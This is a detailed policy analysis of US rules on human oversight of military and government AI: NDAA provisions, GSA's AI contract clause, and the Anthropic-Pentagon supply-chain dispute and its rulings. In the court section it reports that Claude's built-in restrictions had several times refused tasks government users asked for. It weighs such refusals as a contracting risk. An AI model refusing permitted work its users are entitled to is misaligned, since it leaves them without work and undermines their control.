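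Records of "logic" present a different problem because a neural network does not follow a list of rules that an engineer can print out. The contractor can save the inputs, the outputs, the thresholds applied and the other objects the software rejected. An investigator with the same software version could then repeat the decision and vary the inputs to see what changed it. A munition also destroys its memory when it hits the target, so the contractor would have to design it to transmit a short record before impact. If jamming blocked the transmission, the department might have only the settings from before launch.

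The incident repository would need a workable definition of a near miss. If the munition selects a timber lorry and the operator cancels in time, that is plainly a near miss. It is less clear whether the same error counts if it happens in a simulator, or if the software corrects itself after half a second. A supplier that reports everything may look worse than one that reports little, so the contract should define the term and apply it to all bidders.

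The nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate, so AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or help to choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed in a separate bill to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

In the same bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the department to create an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and to write security standards for them. Another section, on "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, could matter to suppliers of intelligence software, whose users already have to cite their sources. Overall, the committee wanted the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, with more controls.

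### How the review itself might change

The committee largely followed a bill by Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence appropriations, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put a much-changed version of the Pentagon's autonomy review into law. The committee may have altered any of these details when it adapted the bill.

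| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapon systems | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", which the bill does not define |
| First review | Before formal development, so early prototypes can come first | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each stage | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who consults the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
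| Length of approval | No expiry date, but a substantial change requires new reviews | Three years; the approval extends to substantially similar variants |
| Main defensive exemption | Supervised weapons protecting crewed sites or vehicles | Supervised weapons that attack equipment to intercept a time-critical or saturation attack, whatever they protect |
| Waiver | Of senior review, for urgent military need | Of the updated legal review, during a conflict or for a compelling national interest |

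A munition in service for ten years would need about three renewals. The supplier should therefore price renewals separately and keep the engineers, test data and old software versions that renewals will require. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need a review unless they fit one of the bill's own exceptions.

The bill would require staff to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons with AI. A weapon without continuous human monitoring could qualify for an exception only if the Secretary of Defense found it safer and more reliable for the job than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The Secretary would then notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The munition's search mode would probably need this exception. *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Senator Chris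 Coons, describes a manual override as necessary until AI reaches reliability "comparable to manned systems". The bill's exception is stricter because the weapon must be better than the supervised alternative.

Coons and Reed also tried to define the "appropriate" level of human judgment, with little success. Their bill would place a weapon at Level 1 if its failure poses little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. It does not specify how much human judgment each level requires, and for weapons it attaches no separate duties to the two levels.

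Suppliers could also have trouble telling which systems the draft bill covers. An "artificial intelligence capability" might include the hypothetical Air Force tool that proposes targets, which the directive may not cover because the tool is not clearly a weapon. But the bill also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", which could exclude the tool. The seeker in a semi-autonomous missile might also count as an AI capability, although the missile's operator selects every target.

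Under the directive, officials can waive the senior review in an emergency but not the legal review. The waiver in the Coons-Reed bill would do the reverse. Officials could postpone the updated legal review, which takes account of the finished weapon, until after fielding, though lawyers would still have completed a preliminary review before development.

### How the House and the separate bills differ

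The House Armed Services Committee relied more on the department to write the rules. Its draft provisions include an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems (section 1513) and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (section 1512). The department could later revise the updated policy itself, while only Congress could change the Senate committee's list.

Rapid deployment could also make careful review harder, depending on which steps officials shorten. A supplier could prepare by keeping its test results and descriptions of known weaknesses ready to reuse with each new model version.

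Both chambers considered ways of collecting reports of AI failures. The House program, in section 1501, covers incidents and vulnerabilities, so it would presumably include security flaws nobody has exploited yet. The Senate repository focuses on how systems behave, including near misses.

Several senators, mostly Democrats, introduced their own bills, and two of the bills differ in ways that matter to contractors. S. 4697 defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's archive of legislation. Under the directive's definition, a weapon must both select and engage targets. Because the bill uses "or", its definition might cover the semi-autonomous munition, which strikes the marked vehicle without further help, and many guided missiles already in service.

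S. 4656 defines a "covered contract" broadly. According to the text on GovInfo, the term includes any agreement to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host, integrate or provide an AI model or system for the department. This would include a cloud company that only hosts another firm's model. Most of the other proposals focus on what the department must do, so this definition would matter to suppliers if it reappeared in a later bill.

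Other Democratic proposals contain more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's text, according to the Arms Control Association. The Coons-Reed bill would forbid the department to use AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That phrase seems to cover data bought from commercial brokers. However, the ban exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law", so it could prohibit little that is not already illegal.

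### The negotiated text of December 2026

The Senate committee's bill never passed the Senate. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote on 14 July to begin considering it failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. The motion needed 60 votes. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, negotiators instead worked from the version the committee reported in June and the bill the House passed on 22 July.

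The result is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its nine divisions include an Intelligence Authorization Act (Division F). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) still described it as a compromise bill on 9 December. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

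It is unclear which human-control provisions survived the negotiations, or in what wording. The provisions in question are the Senate committee's framework, the House provisions on autonomy policy and rapid deployment, and any in the intelligence division.

The negotiated text does retain some related provisions, including operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels (section 226) and a repository for test and evaluation (section 217). Neither heading mentions human judgment, and it is unclear whether the test repository is the incident repository that the Senate committee wanted.

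A supplier can check the outcome by searching the released text for phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", which is safer than relying on section numbers because those often change in negotiation. The search should include Division F and the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators usually explain what they dropped. Until the bill becomes law, a bidder should not price any of its terms as legal requirements, but it can ask the contracting officer who will bear the cost if they take effect during the contract.

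### Statute or department policy

The best argument for a statute is that a stop function requirement set by Congress would survive a new presidential memorandum, a rewritten directive or a decision of the Barrier Removal Board. Companies could then design for it knowing that the next administration would probably want it too.

Coons and Reed had a more immediate reason for their bill, which the press release *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links to the department's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. If the law set the limits, a supplier would not have to bargain for them in each contract and risk losing the business. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urged lawmakers to use the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety,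 ethics and the department's legal obligations. Trust between Congress and the Pentagon was already low after a year of public disagreement, which Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

The argument for department policy is that officials can amend a directive when a new kind of weapon appears and can put sensitive thresholds in a classified document. The right amount of supervision also varies from weapon to weapon, which is hard to capture in one sentence of law. The Coons-Reed bill supports this argument because its levels of judgment do not describe judgment, and its scope is uncertain for some common products. Officials could correct such faults in a directive fairly quickly, but in a statute they would remain until Congress passed another act.

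Congress could safely require a means of stopping the weapon, a record of why it chose its target and a human decision on nuclear launch, because these requirements are unlikely to become outdated. Definitions, exempt classes and approval periods need more frequent revision and would be better left to the department, provided it must report changes to Congress.

Applying a statute would depend partly on the department's operational test office, which the Senate committee gave the job of checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

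## Reading the AI clauses and passing them to subcontractors

The Defense Department's procurement rules appear to have no standard clause on human oversight of AI. A contractor therefore has to look throughout the contract for its oversight duties, many of which are written without the word "oversight". The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that the whole federal government can use, now has a standard AI clause. It covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and applies to defence offices mainly when they buy through GSA.

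### Where a contract contains oversight duties

The examples below are for the hypothetical Air Force tool that proposes targets from drone video and radio signals.

| Part of the contract | Its function | An oversight duty it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work | Describes the job | The software waits for a targeting officer before it nominates a target |
| Data deliverables | List the documents and data that the contractor must hand over, with dates and formats | Monthly error rates by type of object; a manual that describes known weaknesses |
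| Performance standards | Define acceptable work and how the government will check it | A cancellation takes effect within two seconds in 99 of 100 trials |
| Security terms | Control access, networks and incident reports | Only named officers can change the list of steps that the software may start by itself |
| Special clauses | Add terms written for this contract | The contractor gives 30 days' notice before it changes a recognition model |
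| Incorporated policies | Become binding because the contract cites them | The product supports the department's ethical principles for AI |

A contract can state a duty but omit it from the section that would give it effect. For example, if the statement of work requires a log but the data deliverables do not include it, the government may have to negotiate for a copy after a strike goes wrong.

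A clause that incorporates a policy, such as "the contractor shall comply with Directive 3000.09," is hard to apply because most of the directive assigns duties to government officials. The bidder should ask which paragraphs the program office intends to apply and whether a later version of the directive would change the work.

When two parts of a contract conflict, its order of precedence determines which one prevails. In the government's usual terms for commercial products, a software licence ranks above the specification. If the specification requires the supplier to keep logs for two years but the attached licence lets it delete them after 30 days, the licence would probably prevail, and the logs could be gone by the time investigators need them.

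Several standard defence clauses fill part of the gap, though they don't mention AI. Inspection clauses let the government reject software that does not meet the contract, and data-rights clauses determine how it may use manuals and logs. The cybersecurity clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this does not cover model errors such as mistaking an ambulance for a rocket launcher. The program office has to write its own requirement for suppliers to report those errors.

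### What GSA proposed in March 2026

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause issued on 6 March, applied to every kind of AI. A later text has replaced it, but it is still a useful model because it had a paragraph headed "Human Oversight".

The draft made prime contractors responsible for the compliance of any "service provider" whose AI they provided or used in the work. It defined a service provider as any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. A provider did not have to be a subcontractor, or even know about the contract. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the prime would have had to secure the government's rights from AI suppliers at any tier.

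GSA also treated the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in the usual order of precedence. The clause would therefore have overridden the commercial terms of both the contractor and the service provider.

Under the human oversight paragraph, the contractor had to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An AI system that reasoned in steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent had to summarise what it did between the input and the output. The minimum features were:

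- a summary of intermediate actions and decision points
- the choice of model for each request, with the reason
- the method of retrieving data, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

All three features concern traceability. A product could have all of them and still lack a stop button, so a program office that borrows this paragraph should add a requirement for intervention. The summaries need some caution because a model's description of its steps may not match the process that produced the answer. The source excerpts are more useful to a reviewer, who can compare them directly with the answer.

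Other terms in the draft would have helped or hindered oversight in less obvious ways.

| Term | Requirement in the March draft | Likely effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Use rights | A licence for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Hinders: removes a check from outside the government |
| Disclosure | A list of all AI systems used in the contract, within 30 days of award | Helps, though officials have already chosen the supplier |
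| Logging | Tools for detailed records of all processing of government data | Helps: investigators can reconstruct a decision |
| Security incidents | A report within 72 hours, daily updates, and logs kept for at least 90 days | Helps, but an investigation may last longer than 90 days |
| Access to government data | The supplier's staff may look only when strictly necessary, and must log and justify it | Mixed: protects privacy, but hides errors and misuse from the supplier |
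| Model changes | Reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before the old one ends, or 15 days for a minor one | Helps: leaves time to repeat tests and retrain operators |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Helps, but tests the model and not its operators |
| End of contract | Deletion of all government data, normally including logs | Hinders if the agency has not exported the logs |

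Commercial suppliers often find faults by reading what customers typed and how the model replied. The limit on access, which GSA called "eyes off" handling, would have mostly ruled this out, so the agency's own staff would have had to notice faults and send the supplier examples. The draft did require a channel for the government to report operational concerns without classifying them as incidents.

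GSA let an agency and its supplier revise the terms on use rights, privacy, data portability and model changes for an individual order, but not the paragraphs on human oversight or testing. The two could therefore have agreed to narrower use rights, but they could not have waived the audit trail.

### From the draft to a clause in force

GSA planned to add the draft to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies place orders. Contractors objected, and GSA left it out of the spring update (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*). On 17 June GSA published a second draft and took comments until 3 August, so the clause missed the summer update as well. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) gives the issue's complexity as the reason for seeking more feedback.

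GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, which changes its rules for a group of contracts before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and can choose to add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). GSA has given no date for the formal rulemaking.

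| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All kinds | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys, including those in document tools |
| Contractor's internal use | Covered if part of the contract work | Covered if it processed government data | Generally excluded |
| Companies below the prime | Any service provider | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
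| Prime's duty to vet them | None specified, but full responsibility for their compliance | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts", with the prime still responsible for implementing the clause |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are resolved | The same | At any time |

The final clause also requires the contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. If compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply. This matters for oversight because an agency's administrator may be able to switch off a product's approval step.

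It is unclear whether GSA kept the human oversight paragraph. It did keep the government's right to run automated tests, and the contractor must still give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer, because knowing when a model will be withdrawn does not let them try its replacement.

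The clause applies when a defence office orders a covered product under a GSA contract that contains it. GSA planned to issue the Schedule update containing the clause on 6 November, so defence orders could have included it from about then, or earlier if a contracting officer added it to a particular contract. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the proposal also covered governmentwide contracts and OASIS+, GSA's contracts for professional services. The clause does not automatically apply to contracts that the Defense Department awards under its own rules, though a defence contracting officer could copy the wording into them.

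Even then, the clause would leave out much of the technology with the gravest consequences, such as a munition's seeker or the recognition models in a targeting aid, because these are not language models. If the Air Force tool also had a chatbot that summarised target files, the clause could cover the chatbot but not the software that found the truck.

### Industry's objections and GSA's reasons

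Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Much of the criticism concerned how far a prime contractor can control companies it does not employ. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* had warned in March that primes often cannot see or control what their AI suppliers do.

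In June, GSA responded by naming four supplier roles and giving each its own flow-down terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that this made the duties clearer but still left the prime contractor to get every company to accept them. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the arrangement unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no agreement with the prime contractor and no reason to sign one.

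Bruce Andrews of Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely accepted this. The rule is sensible for protecting data, since a developer that never receives the government's files cannot leak them. It is less satisfactory for oversight, because the developer may know more than anyone about the model's weaknesses, but the clause does not require it to tell the operator about them.

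Other objections concerned the clause's scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) described the June trigger, government data "processed by" a language model, as ambiguous and out of line with commercial practice. The final clause is narrower and applies only if language-model functions are a material feature of the product. It is still debatable whether that covers, say, a maintenance database with a built-in assistant that few people use.

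GSA said it wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence. A spokesperson told Will that the changes would cut duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more workable for commercial firms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, acknowledged many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market.

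### What M-25-22 and the order on "unbiased" models add

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, while M-25-21 covers how they use it. M-25-22 excludes national security systems, so it would apply to the hypothetical benefits office's claims software but not to the Air Force tool. It directs agencies to specify in the contract who owns the data, to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to make it practical to change suppliers. For high-impact uses, the contract must also let the agency carry out M-25-21's minimum practices. This gives a program office good grounds to require test access, monitoring data and operator training from the supplier.

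The memorandum also favours American AI. GSA's March draft turned that preference into a ban on foreign systems and components. The June draft moved towards screening suppliers by risk, which PSC welcomed.

Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, limits agencies to language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It allows exceptions for national security systems. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a user guide. Suppliers must also give users a way to report bad outputs. Operators can use the documents to learn a model's limits.

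The final GSA clause drops most references to the principles. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The uncertainty requirement is the most relevant to oversight, because a caseworker is more likely to check a claim if the software flags that two documents disagree.

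The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the reduced text left less opportunity for political misuse, but still some room for an official to coerce a supplier. Nobody can write a reliable acceptance test for an undefined phrase, so a supplier should ask for the government's test questions, or at least examples of answers that would fail, though the March draft did not oblige the government to share them.

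### One clause and three companies

Suppose the benefits office orders its claims software through the GSA Schedule. The prime contractor holds the Schedule contract and runs the service. An integrator builds the software, which sends each family's letter to a language model hosted by another company. The integrator clicked "accept" on the hosting company's standard terms, and the prime contractor has no agreement with that company.

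The letters are government data. The final clause's definition of a subcontractor includes vendors that serve another subcontractor and handle such data, so it covers both the integrator and the model supplier. The prime puts the required terms into its subcontract and requires the integrator to get the model supplier to agree to them. It also collects a signed attestation from each company and keeps a record of how it vetted them. An attestation is only a promise, so the prime would be wise to run some invented claims through the system and check that it holds refusals for a caseworker.

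The integrator then compares the supplier's standard terms with the clause and the order, and finds these differences:

- The supplier may keep letters for 30 days and let its staff read any that its safety filter flags. The order forbids both.
- The supplier may replace the model with a week's notice. The office needs a month to test a new version on old claims.
- The supplier requires a person to review every decision to refuse a benefit. The order does not mention this.

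Between the government and the prime, the GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through terms. But the model supplier never agreed to the clause, so it can still enforce its own terms against the integrator, perhaps by suspending the account. The claims service would then stop, and the government would hold the prime responsible, even though the prime has no contract with the model supplier.

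The integrator should therefore negotiate before the prime bids. The supplier may offer a government version of its service with no data retention and longer notice of changes. If it refuses, the integrator can choose another supplier or run an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's developer would then handle no government data, and the clauses would flow down no further than the integrator. The terms on foreign control would still apply, because GSA exempted only fully open models (those that publish their code and data as well as their parameters) and certain open-source components. The integrator would also have to investigate the model's mistakes without the developer's help.

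The supplier's demand for human review does not conflict with the order. The office should keep the review regardless, because screening claims for fraud is a high-impact use and M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight for such uses. On a national security system, the supplier's term might be the most specific rule on human review in any of the documents. A licence like the one in GSA's March draft could have removed that term, which is one reason suppliers and the government have fought over "any lawful use" terms.

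### Questions to ask before bidding

A bidder should send its questions through the solicitation's formal process and ask the government to issue important answers as amendments, since an informal reply may not be binding. Competitors will usually see the questions and answers.

1. Which clauses, attachments and policies contain duties on human control of the AI, and which version of each policy applies?
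2. Which actions need a person's approval, and which may the system take while a person watches?
3. How quickly must a stop command work, and under what conditions will the government test it?
4. Does the contract include GSA's AI clause, or might the contracting officer add it later?
5. If the clause has no human oversight paragraph, where does the contract require an audit trail and a means of intervention?
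6. Which document prevails if the specification conflicts with a supplier's licence?
7. Which companies below the prime count as handling government data, and which terms must each of them accept?
8. May the contractor's engineers look at government data to investigate a wrong output, and who gives permission?
9. Which errors must the contractor report when there has been no security breach, to whom, and by when?
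10. Which logs must the contractor deliver, and who keeps them after the contract ends?
11. How much notice must the contractor give before a model changes, and who repeats the acceptance test?

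## When a supplier wants stricter limits than the government

Under the "any lawful use" term, the government decides how much human control is enough, through law, department policy and the chain of command. A supplier can influence that decision only through its contract, its usage policy and the design of its product. This usually causes no trouble, because the supplier wants nothing the government would refuse. But in early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, insisted on two limits the department would not accept, and the department excluded it.

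The case for letting the government set the limits is partly about accountability. Voters can remove a president and a court-martial can try an officer, but neither can do much about a software company's usage policy. Another argument is that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses, which Thayer (2026) stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

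Suppliers can reply that they know best where their models fail, and that nobody has to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. This reply supports Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare better than its limit on the mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, which is a technical claim that the government can test and that a better model might make out of date. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may well be right, but engineers have no special authority on the question, and Congress would be the better body to settle it.

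### How the dispute developed

The fullest public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. While both limits were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

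That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, exchanged drafts from December to early March. Michael later said that Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He regarded this as giving Anthropic an approval role in military operations.

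On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Under a heading that replaced "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. The department's position in one negotiation had become its general policy, which presumably left Michael less room to compromise.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile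 because they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determinations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

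### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, plus extracting data, but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
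| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

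Lin concluded that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a company stating its contract terms openly is not an adversary. The evidence also did not support the department's main fear. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, or see what users typed. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

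By 24 March Michael had stopped alleging mid-operation interference and was relying instead on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The California court noted that many defence software vendors pose the same risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered less intrusive measures, such as changing suppliers. Lin thought the public attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and their timing, showed retaliation for speech. But she said the department was free to choose another AI vendor.

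In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude; these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked; and a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

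The majority also held that the supply-chain act does not require a bad motive. The judges defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Openly refusing to let a model do something can therefore create a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

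Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In her view, Congress wrote the act to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable.

The majority has a respectable argument from the wording, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But its definition seems to cover much ordinary licensing. A program that won't open for the 501st user of a 500-user licence also denies a function, though the supplier does this openly and for commercial reasons. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Henderson's worry is serious because judges who defer heavily to the department on national security will seldom overturn such a finding.

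The facts behind the majority's conclusion also look weaker in the California record. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but every competing model is also a black box.

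Lin's findings resolve only part of the problem. A model that its maker can no longer access can still refuse a task because of how the maker trained it. For an officer in the middle of an operation, that refusal has the same effect as if the company had intervened.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition also relies on the ruling's conflict with the California decision.

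The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

The exclusion under the supply-chain act stands for now. In April the same judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the department's AI supply during a war. The act lets the department refuse to contract with Anthropic and bar subcontracts that use the company for the department's work.

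The California ruling covers the wider measures, including the president's order to other agencies and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported that ban. A defence contractor can therefore apparently keep using Claude for unrelated commercial customers, but should not use it in work for the department. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome in Law360, goes further than the rulings require, suggesting that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping may appeal to a company that cannot easily show which engineers used which model on which project.

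### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and then published some of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The published wording also cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 on testing. OpenAI later announced additional wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

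The clause on weapons applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than control, so the department could argue that no policy requires human control of a particular weapon and that the clause does not apply to it. OpenAI could answer that "human control" here includes the judgment and supervision that the directive requires. The published text does not settle which reading is correct. Anthropic's limit applied whether or not department policy allowed the weapon.

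OpenAI also pointed to safeguards outside the clause, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety layer and have cleared employees involved. Cloud delivery rules out use in some weapons, such as a munition that has to work with its radio off. It would not stop a model from proposing targets, or from sending orders to a drone while the drone is connected.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". He runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the department broke with Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

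None of the other suppliers seems to have published its contract. Hegseth said they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted the term as offered. His remark does not show what they agreed about filters, updates or support, which may matter as much.

### If the policy behind a clause changes

When a contract refers to law or policy, its exact wording determines whether it still protects anything after the policy changes. For example, if the department rewrote Directive 3000.09 and dropped the senior review of autonomous weapons, a contract that cites the directive might no longer require that review.

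| Wording in the contract | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| "In accordance with applicable department policy" | The limit loosens with the policy |
| "In accordance with Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023" | The old text probably still applies as a contract term |
| "The system shall not attack a person unless an operator has approved that attack" | None; the limit does not depend on the policy |

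OpenAI has said that its agreement holds the department to the laws and policies in force when the agreement was signed. The sentence on testing supports this because it cites the directive by date. The sentence on human control has no date, so "requires" could refer to the policy at the time of signing or at the time of use. A supplier that wants the policy at signing to apply should add its date or attach it to the contract.

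Fixing the date offers limited protection because it also preserves officials' power to approve a weapon that attacks people with nobody watching, and their power to waive the review. Only the third wording sets a minimum level of human involvement, and the department refused to accept that kind of wording from Anthropic.

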